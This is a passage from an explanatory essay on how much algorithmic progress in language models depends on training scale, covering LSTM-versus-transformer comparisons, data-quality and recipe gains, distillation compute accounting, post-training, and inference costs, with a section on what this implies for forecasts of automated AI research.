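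*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses a regression to estimate the gain from the transformer and finds a much smaller one, which it describes as more than 10% of the decade's algorithmic innovation. But the regression assumes the gain is the same at every scale. If the gain grows with compute, the regression would attribute that growth to the passage of time, making it look like a steady stream of new inventions.

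The regression's estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations and errors in the slopes could explain the difference. Data and tokenizers alone would explain most of it. For their small-scale total, they used published estimates of about 3-fold for data and 1.6-fold for tokenizers. Applying the same factors here would raise the total from 3,360 to about 16,000.

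This near agreement is weak evidence, because the regression is so uncertain that many different results would also have been consistent with it. Its 95% interval for the halving time implies a total gain of between about 190-fold and 17-million-fold over the nine years from 2014 to 2023.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho objects that the study extrapolates "heroically" over five orders of magnitude in compute. A difference in slope between tiny models might shrink or disappear in large ones. Ho would like the experiment repeated on much larger models, and he says the runs were small because the project had a limited compute budget.

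The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. If an LSTM needs about 1,300 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it needs about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run in the experiment used.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their estimate of the total gain depends on the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes. They made the difference 25% smaller or larger while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where they have data, and the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the slope without fixing the curves at any point in the data, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The narrower range is more meaningful because the wider one includes curves that no longer fit the experiments. Varying the assumed irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 affected the estimate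 much less.

The statistical margins on the slopes are at most 0.001, much smaller than 25%, but they don't include errors from tuning or the choice of data. The paper's estimates have also changed between versions. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave an extrapolated total gain of 6,930-fold over the same period, about twice the current estimate. The gap they measured at a loss of 5.3 has grown by a quarter, from 6.3-fold in the earlier version to 7.9-fold now.

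Gundlach and colleagues treat the two transformer slopes, 0.089 and 0.093, as practically equal. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, however, the difference would roughly double the modern transformer's advantage over the older one. They extrapolate the LSTM's slope literally but not this smaller difference, and they give no clear rule for which differences to extrapolate.

### Was the LSTM at a disadvantage?

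Gundlach and colleagues could compare the transformer's slope with published work, but they found very little research on scaling LSTMs. Their transformer slope of 0.093 is close to the slopes between 0.092 and 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found using the same tokenizer and slightly different text.

If the LSTMs were tuned less well as they got larger, their slope would flatten and the transformer's advantage would appear to grow with scale. Tuning that was equally poor at every size would change the size of the gap but not make it grow. Some of the settings could have made tuning worse for larger LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate on models up to a width of 256 and extrapolated the trend to larger ones, including the four largest LSTMs, which had widths from 288 to 384.

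The LSTMs also had a single layer at every size, so they grew only wider, while the transformers grew wider and deeper. Gundlach and colleagues tested a two-layer LSTM, and it performed worse at every size they tried. That result supports using one layer in small models, but it is little evidence about an LSTM trained with 10^25 FLOP, because nobody would build one that large with a single layer.

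The training method may also have limited the LSTM. Passages were 128 tokens long, but updates to the LSTM's weights took account of only 32 tokens at a time, a setting from a strong 2017 recipe. This could make it harder for larger LSTMs to learn connections across a whole passage. A modest error in the LSTM's slope is plausible and would change the total considerably, though none of this shows that well-trained LSTMs would match transformers.

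The study also includes no experiments on training data or on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The gains from either could depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an analysis by the research group Forethought, cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. It also argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts, probably works better in larger models, because a small model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. But the analysis found no measurements of how the saving in compute changes with model size.

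### Why the yearly rate depends on the reference

When gains depend on scale, two people can measure the same models and get different rates of progress because they compare them with different baselines. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same methods but train with more compute each year. The models become 63% more compute-efficient every year compared with LSTMs, because each new model trains at a scale where an LSTM is at a greater disadvantage. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, in which every token passes through the whole network, so the annual improvement over that baseline is 0%.

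The 0% figure follows from an assumption that mixtures of experts double efficiency at every scale. Forethought points to newer work that found larger gains, which also grew with compute. One estimate is a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and another is a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but if either is roughly right, mixtures of experts are also becoming more efficient relative to ordinary transformers.

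Even leaving aside mixtures of experts, a measured rate of 63% a year against an old design like the LSTM doesn't show whether developers are still finding better methods. If compute stopped growing, measured progress against the LSTM would stop too.

Developers with small compute budgets have also seen much less progress by this measure. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, total algorithmic progress over a decade could be only about 20-fold. At the Moore's Law rate of doubling every two years, hardware would have improved 32-fold over the same period. So the common claim that algorithms have improved much faster than chips may hold only for large training runs.

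### Did growing compute shape the research?

These results may mean that large gains are only possible at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*: researchers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. Economists call this directed technical change. A lab that plans to train a model ten times larger next year has much more reason to look for methods that work well at that size than to perfect methods for small models.

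They illustrate the problem with two simple formulas. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute:

capability = A × T

In that case a better algorithm always helps. An extreme version of scale dependence is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 20 does nothing until compute grows as well. A brilliant research team without additional compute would soon run out of ways to improve its models.

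Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong. "Conclusively" is too strong for a result that depends on one comparison between small models. Even if the result is right, it describes the algorithms researchers have found so far. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

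The nanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support, since entrants cut training time about 31-fold by March 2026 with the same modest target. But much of the speedup came from applying known research to an old recipe, including techniques that others had developed while compute was growing. The speedrun shows that people can find large savings at a fixed small scale, but not that they could keep finding them for long without growth in compute elsewhere.

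### Forecasts of automated AI research

These questions matter most for predicting what happens if AI systems take over AI research. Better AI systems might find better algorithms, which would make the next systems better still. People who expect runaway progress, often called a software intelligence explosion, think this could happen even if the supply of chips stayed the same.

Forecasts usually focus on the returns to research. If doubling cumulative research effort doubles compute efficiency, the returns are 1. If it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. In the standard models, returns above 1 lead to runaway progress, and returns below 1 make progress fade out. Ho notes in his Epoch AI essay that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

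Many estimates of the returns to AI research assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Ho's best guess is now tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, once all training compute is counted. He argues that faster progress from the same research effort means higher returns, which makes runaway progress more likely. But he also argues that the estimates may count gains from training larger models as gains from research. If developers made most of the gains by scaling up a few old inventions, the returns to research are lower than they appear, and a shortage of training compute could hold back even a very large number of AI researchers.

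In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whether AI progress starts to accelerate by itself depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Progress then starts to accelerate by itself if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8.

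They estimate the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported becoming four times as productive with AI. Spread over the 16 points gained since February 2025, a fourfold increase is about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true effect is probably further below the threshold. They also expect the effect to increase as AI systems become more useful in research.

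Putting Ho's tenfold rate into the same formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also have grown faster in the years when efficiency grew tenfold, which would raise the threshold again. Scale dependence also raises the threshold. Using an earlier version of the results from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that efficiency between 2017 and 2025 doubled about every seven months for developers whose compute grew with the trend, and about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. A 13-month doubling time would raise the threshold to about 26%. Most of the progress at constant compute came from the switch to transformers, so progress would be slower still without another change of that size.

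A lower past rate of progress at constant compute doesn't settle what the future rate would be. Forethought argues that each level of compute may make new useful algorithms available. Past progress at 10^18 FLOP would then be a poor guide to what AI researchers could find with runs of 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP. There might be many more improvements to discover at those scales, or fewer. Forethought therefore thinks scale dependence could reasonably make someone either more or less confident that runaway progress is possible.

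Whether gains grow with scale has clearer consequences for proposals to limit the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a limit of 10^24 FLOP. It also proposes banning some algorithmic research, partly because a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability would soon weaken the limit. Forethought argues that if most of that fall depends on growing compute, the limit would work for longer and the research ban would be less necessary. This argument is weaker for capabilities that developers can reproduce by training on better data or on the outputs of stronger models, since those savings may not need larger runs.

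Experiments are another possible bottleneck. A method that helps only in large models may look useless in small tests, as method B did in the earlier example, and many methods that look good in small tests fail at larger scale. With a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers would have to choose between many small experiments that might mislead them and a few large ones. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up nanoGPT training. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on one task, so it can't show how stronger systems would do, but it fits the view that the easy improvements run out quickly.

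Ho sees several ways around a shortage of training compute. AI systems doing research might find a design that uses existing budgets much better, even if it looks unpromising in small models, or many improvements that help at every scale. He thinks both are probably hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found more of them already, though he admits that a very large number of highly capable AI researchers might succeed where people have not. Looking into scale dependence made him think runaway progress is less likely, but he doesn't think the compute bottleneck is strong enough to rule it out. He still gives something like a 15% chance to an extreme case in which efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year.

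Ho's main doubt about the bottleneck concerns data. In the year before his essay, AI systems became much more capable without much growth in training compute. This is hard to explain with scale-dependent algorithms, because their gains need larger runs. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause, and if AI systems can produce better data themselves, they might keep improving without larger runs.

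## How much of the gain comes from better data and from larger models' outputs

Ho suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress, but this is hard to check with published models because developers change their data and methods together. In his essay for Epoch AI, he compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency rose tenfold every year, it would have risen about a millionfold between the two. Their designs don't seem different enough to him to explain a gain that large, so he thinks most of it comes from data, including text written by larger models.

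### Why better data looks like a compute saving

The formula C = 6ND counts every token equally, whether it comes from a physics textbook or from spam. Suppose a developer trains a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, half of which don't help it on a given test. Removing that half cuts training compute from 1.2 × 10^20 to 6 × 10^19 FLOP and leaves the score about the same. Judged only by score and compute, this looks like a twofold efficiency gain, although the algorithm hasn't changed. The total usually excludes the compute used to sort the text.

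Loss can't measure the gain from better data. A model's loss on text like its training data depends heavily on how predictable that text is. A model trained on one sentence repeated a billion times would reach a loss near zero but be useless. Testing every model on the same text removes that problem but favours models trained on similar text. A model trained on old forum posts will predict forum posts better than one trained on textbooks, but may still answer chemistry questions less accurately. Researchers therefore compare datasets by how well models trained on them score on tasks, and the results depend on which tasks they choose.

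Several estimates in earlier sections are based on loss, including the regression for 2012 to 2023 and the comparison of LSTMs with transformers. They include the benefit of better data only as far as it helps a model predict the test text, so the gain on practical tasks could be much larger. Fogelson, a coauthor of the LSTM study, has clarified that the study doesn't claim data must account for the gap between its total efficiency gain and the regression's.

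### Seven recipes and seven datasets

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that varies methods and data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one published training recipe, meaning the architecture, optimizer, starting values and learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, which adds rotary embeddings, RMSNorm, SwiGLU and other refinements. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection whose makers trained a classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

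Patel and Han trained models from scratch at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. For each combination of recipe and dataset, they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same dataset. Loss is a fair way to compare these models because the data stay the same. All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer and read up to 2,048 tokens at a time. They set the learning rate by testing five combinations of model size and data and fitting a formula to the results. They didn't do this for OLMo-2 because its developers had already published good settings for small models.

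They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. The gain is the factor by which a newer recipe or dataset reduces the compute needed to reach the older one's score. At 10^19 FLOP, they found:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Yearly gain | Range (one standard deviation) | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 1.24-fold | 1.19 to 1.29 | 3.7-fold |
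| Newer dataset | 1.51-fold | 1.45 to 1.57 | 12.0-fold |
| Both | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 | about 15-fold |

The gain from better data depends on the test. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions, computer code and biomedical papers, did much worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han explain that OLMES tests the kind of English found on ordinary web pages, and much of the Pile's content doesn't help with that. A test of programming or patent law could well reverse the order.

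At the largest budget, the GPT-NeoX recipe unexpectedly scored below the older GPT-2 recipe, although it reached a lower loss when both trained on the same educational text. Patel and Han suspect that noise in the test scores caused this. They also expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to exceed the published ranges, because they tuned little besides the learning rate.

### Do the two gains add up?

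Patel and Han describe the gains from recipes and data as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset once at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and predicted each score by adding one number for the recipe and one for the dataset. These sums explain 88% of the variation in scores. But if the two compute savings were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, while the newest recipe and dataset together achieve only a 15-fold saving.

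Both results can hold because additive scores don't always give savings that multiply. Suppose that, at some budget, the new recipe adds 0.57 points to the score, the new data adds 1.08, and the two together add exactly 1.65. If a tenfold increase in compute adds one point for every combination of recipe and data, the separate savings of 3.7-fold and 12-fold multiply to a joint saving of 44-fold. But if the newest combination gains 1.4 points from a tenfold increase, its score falls to the 2019 level after its compute is cut by only 1.65/1.4, or 1.18, powers of ten, so the joint saving is 15-fold.

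The gains from the newest recipe and dataset may also overlap. The 88% describes the whole grid, so one combination can fall well short of its predicted score without changing that figure much. Chance may also contribute, but its effect would have to be fairly large, because even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to about 26-fold over six years, while the high end of the joint range is 20-fold.

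The 15-fold figure applies to a developer who has updated both the data and the recipe since 2019. The share of that saving due to data depends on which update is counted first. If the data are counted first, they save a factor of 12 and the recipe adds only a factor of 1.25. If the recipe is counted first, it saves a factor of 3.7 and the data add a factor of about 4. Data contribute more in either order, but their share on a logarithmic scale ranges from about half to about nine-tenths. Averaging the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives about 72%.

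### Would larger models give the same answer?

The largest runs in this experiment used about 10^19 FLOP, roughly 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3. The Chinchilla formula recommends training on roughly 7 billion tokens with that budget. OpenWebText has more than that, so the experiment measures the benefit of better text but almost none of the benefit of more text. At 10^22 FLOP, the formula recommends 320 billion tokens. A developer would have to repeat OpenWebText about 35 times to reach that number, so the larger size of newer datasets would itself be an advantage.

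The benefit of strict filtering might shrink as models grow, however. Patel and Han argue that a small model has too little capacity to spend any on poor text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Strict filtering can also leave so little text that a large run has to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. Leading developers make the shortage worse by training models on far more text than the Chinchilla formula recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to use.

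DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing datasets, fixes the training recipe and lets researchers select data from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text. DataComp-LM used a classifier to filter the pool and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, with about 10,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. The model scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less compute. Careful selection therefore still helps at this scale, but the 6.6-fold saving overstates its effect, because Meta could have reached the same score with less compute by training a larger model on less text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B for longer because it wanted a small model that takes little compute to run.

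*DataDecide* (2025) tested how well small runs predict which of 25 datasets will work best for a billion-parameter model. According to Ai2, the research institute that developed OLMo-2, results on MMLU and ARC's easier questions are highly predictable with 10,000 times less compute. This result makes it more likely that Patel and Han's better datasets would also be better for larger models. It doesn't show that the gain would still be 12-fold, because the best dataset can remain the best while its advantage shrinks.

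The 3.7-fold gain for recipes probably understates progress in model design. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch from LSTMs. It also leaves out mixtures of experts, which OLMo-2 doesn't use. If mixtures of experts double efficiency, the recipe gain rises to 7.4-fold, still below the 12-fold gain for data. Forethought cites estimates that they improve efficiency 7- and 20-fold, which would put recipes ahead, though those estimates come from larger runs. Because the experiment used short texts and the same tokenizer for every model, it also excludes gains from better tokenizers and from handling long documents.

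Patel and Han add that many advances in model design matter mainly because they make larger runs possible. Without them, a large run might become unstable, run out of memory or take too long. Their version of the GPT-3 recipe was sometimes unstable on the Pile even at small scale. If an old recipe can't complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain of its replacement has no meaningful value at that size. They say their 1.57-fold yearly gain is far below the regression's threefold partly because it omits such effects.

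### The case that data drives most progress

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) proposed an experiment much like this one a year earlier, and expected datasets to matter far more than methods. He argued that the core methods had hardly changed between 2022 and 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, but performs much better. Millidge attributes the difference to Qwen3's larger datasets and, above all, to their closer match to the skills that benchmarks test. Qwen3's training data includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2's was mostly lightly filtered web pages.

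He also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell. The developers pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they buy copies of websites and computer systems in which models can practise tasks.

Millidge writes from experience in the field and concedes that, without detailed evidence, his case is "theoretically just vibes". The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 can't separate the effect of data quality from the effects of data quantity and additional compute. The spending shows that developers expect better data to help, but it doesn't measure how much compute better data saves. Millidge also makes exceptions for some methods, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and thought algorithms were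 starting to contribute more by 2025.

A rough estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* supports the same conclusion. It divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the known total, but the 5-fold and 8-fold figures are reasonably close to what Patel and Han later measured.

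Patel and Han's result supports Millidge's general claim but doesn't test the part he stresses most, because their datasets are mostly selections from the same archive of web pages and include no expert demonstrations or synthetic data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes more data of the same kind, better examples of skills already in the data, and examples of skills that are missing. Patel and Han's experiment mainly concerns better examples. Selection can't supply missing skills or keep improving a fixed supply of text forever.

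### How a model learns from another model

Researchers call the larger model in distillation the teacher and the smaller one the student. Ordinary training tells a model only which token came next. In the original form of distillation, the teacher reads the same text and gives a probability for every possible token. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, give the example of a missing word after "the beginning of a beautiful". BERT considers "day" and "life" likely and gives small probabilities to many other words. The student's loss is

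L = −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ

where tᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and sᵢ is the student's. Ordinary training uses the same formula with t equal to 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. The teacher's probabilities carry more information per example, since they also show which other words would have made sense.

To make synthetic data, a developer writes prompts, the teacher answers them, and the developer discards poor answers, for instance after running code or checking a calculation. The student then trains on the remaining text in the ordinary way. This requires only the teacher's text, so it works even with a closed model, and using closed models this way has led to disputes between developers.

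### Counting the teacher's compute

Published compute totals normally include the student's training and leave out the teacher's. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the full cost. With the usual approximation for operations per token, it is

C = 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they were trained on. The terms give the compute for training the student, running the teacher on the student's training text, and training the teacher.

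Suppose a teacher model with 10 billion parameters was trained on 200 billion tokens, and a student with 1 billion parameters is trained on 20 billion. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Running the teacher takes 4 × 10^20, more than three times as much, and training the teacher took 1.2 × 10^22. The usual count includes only the student's training, which is about 1% of the total compute.

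Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation works better than ordinary training. If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does at least as well. If the developer also has to train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training always gives the better model for the same total compute. A stronger teacher can produce a worse student, because the student can't imitate it well enough. These results all concern loss on ordinary web text, so they don't show how much training on synthetic problems improves a model's mathematics or programming.

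DistilBERT is a common example of a large saving. It has 40% fewer parameters than BERT and keeps 97% of its score on GLUE, a set of language tests. Ho's essay repeats a claim that it needed only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Taken at face value, that is a 33-fold saving. Including the teacher changes the result, with BERT's training set at 100 units:

| What the total includes | Compute per student | Saving compared with BERT |
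|---|---|---|
| Student only | 3 | 33-fold |
| Student and BERT, shared by 100 students | 4 | 25-fold |
| Student and BERT, shared by 10 students | 13 | 8-fold |
| Student and BERT, for one student | 103 | none |

The 3% figure seems to come from confusing BERT with RoBERTa. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on eight chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They compared this with RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT that was trained on 1,024 chips of the same type for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours. The ratio is 2.9%, but DistilBERT's teacher was BERT, and RoBERTa's developers had trained it for much longer than BERT. The saving compared with BERT was therefore probably much smaller.

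DistilBERT also scores lower than BERT on GLUE, at 77.0 against 79.5. ELMo, an earlier system, scored 68.7, so DistilBERT kept only 77% of BERT's improvement over ELMo. A compute-equivalent gain requires equal performance, and the last 2.5 points might have required much more compute.

Part of the saving came from reusing BERT's trained layers, not from its outputs. Sanh and colleagues started DistilBERT with a copy of every second layer of BERT. When they used random starting values instead, the GLUE score fell by 3.7 points, more than the 3.0 points it lost when they left out training on BERT's probabilities.

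A company that already has a teacher model, or can download one, does save compute through distillation, but an estimate of the compute needed to develop a capability from scratch has to include the teacher's. Fixed-score studies mostly measure the saving for people who already have access to a teacher. Distillation can't be the only reason for the high rates these studies find, though. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

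### Why distillation doesn't raise the frontier by itself

Suppose capability again equals log10 C under ordinary training, and the best existing model used 10^25 FLOP and has a capability of 25. If distillation can reproduce any existing model with a thirtieth of the compute, a new model with a capability of 25 takes only 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. But distillation with 10^25 FLOP can't produce a capability of about 26.5, as multiplying the budget by 30 would suggest, because no existing model has that capability to reproduce. A model would first have to reach it another way, which takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP with ordinary training.

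Busbridge and colleagues found that a student model can sometimes outperform its teacher, but that ordinary training with enough compute does at least as well as distillation. A more promising way to improve the most capable models is to have the teacher work on each problem for longer, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on them. The new model can then produce such answers more quickly. Forethought expects this to work even beyond the level of human experts, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. It also expects progress to become harder there, since developers can no longer draw on what people already know, and text written by AI often teaches a model less than text written by people. Counting only the compute used to train the new model omits the compute used to produce the answers.

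## Gains in post-training and in the cost of running models

Most of the estimates so far reflect pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They omit post-training, the next stage, where developers now put a large part of their effort. Anson Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, calls this omission "especially egregious" because leading developers rely so heavily on training models to reason. Pretraining estimates also leave out the cost of running the finished model.

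### What post-training adds

A pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by first training it on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. To build a reasoning model, developers also give it problems whose answers can be checked, such as problems in mathematics or programming. The model attempts each problem many times, software checks the attempts, and training makes the tokens in the successful ones more likely. After this training, the model writes out much longer reasoning before it answers.

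Ho lists two estimates of how much compute post-training methods save. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that a single post-training technique usually improved results as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times would have. These rough calculations covered models that predate reasoning models. In 2025, Ho and Berg estimated a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The tenfold figure is the one-time gain from adding reasoning training, not a yearly rate.

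Some effects of post-training are hard to express as compute savings. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes puts learning from human preferences, long reasoning and tool use in a separate category for this reason. If no amount of pretraining would make an old model follow instructions reliably, the compute-equivalent gain from post-training has no finite value.

### Why post-training has no reliable trend

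To estimate a yearly rate for post-training, an analyst needs to know how much compute many different models used for it. In the reasoning stage, compute depends on how many attempts the model made and how long they were. Writing a token takes about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of active parameters, and learning from it takes about 6N more. If a model with 50 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, the total is about 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP. With 160 attempts per problem, it would be ten times as much, and outsiders usually can't tell which is closer to the truth.

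The missing figure for post-training compute has a large effect on the estimated efficiency gain. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 10^24 FLOP, and post-training raises its score to a level that would otherwise take 10^25 FLOP of pretraining. If post-training used 10^22 FLOP, the gain is a factor of 9.9. If it used as much compute as pretraining, the gain is a factor of 5, and if it used four times as much, the gain is a factor of 2. An analyst who ignores post-training compute would report a factor of 10 in every case. If developers increased that compute every year, the analyst would also mistake some of the effect of the added compute for better methods.

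Ho says there is too little public data to work out a trend in post-training gains. The studies of recent models by Scher and by Ho and colleagues capture some of the benefit of post-training, but their compute figures mostly cover pretraining. The main yearly estimate Ho knows of is a threefold gain, which comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. Anthropic calls it an "informal estimate" and gives no reasoning for it. Ho also cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves, so the size of the gain may depend on scale.

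### Trading training compute for inference compute

As Meta did with Llama 3 8B, a developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one on more text. The Chinchilla formula shows how much extra training compute this takes. All four models below have the same predicted loss, 2.14:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per token in use (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
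| 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^10 |
| 2.6 billion | 770 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^9 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.6 trillion | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^9 |
| 1.04 billion | 8.2 trillion | 5.1 × 10^22 | 2.1 × 10^9 |

Halving the model's size takes only 20% more training compute, which the developer recovers after users have processed roughly 400 billion tokens. But a model a tenth of the original size would need more than 10^17 training tokens, hundreds of times more than the pool of web text behind DataComp-LM. Developers can shrink models further with distillation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that a tenfold saving in inference compute takes 10 to 100 times more training compute.

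The algorithm is the same throughout the table, yet the 2.6-billion-parameter model would count as slightly less efficient than the original in a study of training compute and twice as efficient in a study of running costs.

Reasoning models do the opposite, using less compute in training and more per answer. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model with ten times the training compute has 2.8 times as many parameters, so each token takes 2.8 times as much compute to produce. Suppose a reasoning model matches the larger model's capability with a tenth of the training compute but writes ten times as many tokens per answer. Each of its answers then takes about 3.6 times as much compute as the larger model's. Whether the reasoning model saves compute overall depends on how many questions people ask it.

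### Tokens, prices and finished tasks

Four quantities help measure the compute and money needed to use a model, and one can fall while another rises. FLOP per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters. Price per token depends on that compute and on the seller's other costs and profit margin. Tokens per task depends on the length of the input and output. Price per completed task depends on token prices, the number of tokens used, and how often the model succeeds.

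Suppose a new model costs a tenth as much per token as an old one but uses twenty times as many tokens:

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 50 billion | halved |
| FLOP per token | 2 × 10^11 | 10^11 | halved |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | 10 times lower |
| Tokens per task | 5,000 | 100,000 | 20 times higher |
| FLOP per task | 10^15 | 10^16 | 10 times higher |
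| Price per task | $0.05 | $0.10 | doubled |

If both models always succeed, the task now costs twice as much. But if the old model succeeds on 30% of attempts and the new one on 90%, and the user can recognise a failure and retry, a completed task costs about 17 cents with the old model and 11 cents with the new one. A task that the old model can never do has no old price for comparison.

Sellers charge different rates for different kinds of tokens, so multiplying total tokens by a single price can give a badly wrong estimate of the bill. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps, rereads its earlier work at every step, and sellers offer a large discount on text the system has recently processed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of programming tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. At the lowest reasoning effort, discounted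 rereading made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the cost, while newly written text made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost.

The way a developer organises an agent also affects its running cost. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about data and calculated their costs from October 2026 list prices. An average task cost $0.055 with a GLM model and $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra. Dividing the work among several agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models, although token prices stayed the same.

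### Falling prices at a fixed score

The most widely quoted figures describe price per token. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching performance milestones on six benchmarks. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI warned that they might not continue. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the period as April 2023 to March 2025.

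These figures don't account for changes in the number of tokens per task. If the older model in the worked example set the milestone, this method would record a tenfold fall in price for a task that had become twice as expensive.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead. They recovered old token prices from archived web pages, always taking the cheapest seller, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on the test. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

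log(price of the run) = constant + a × (score in log-odds) + b × (date)

so that b gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. In their main analysis, they dropped any model that cost more and scored worse than an earlier one.

| Benchmark | Models | Yearly price fall | 90% interval | After removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | All | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.7-fold |
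| GPQA Diamond (science) | Open-weight | 4.6-fold | 2.2 to 9.6 | 3.2-fold |
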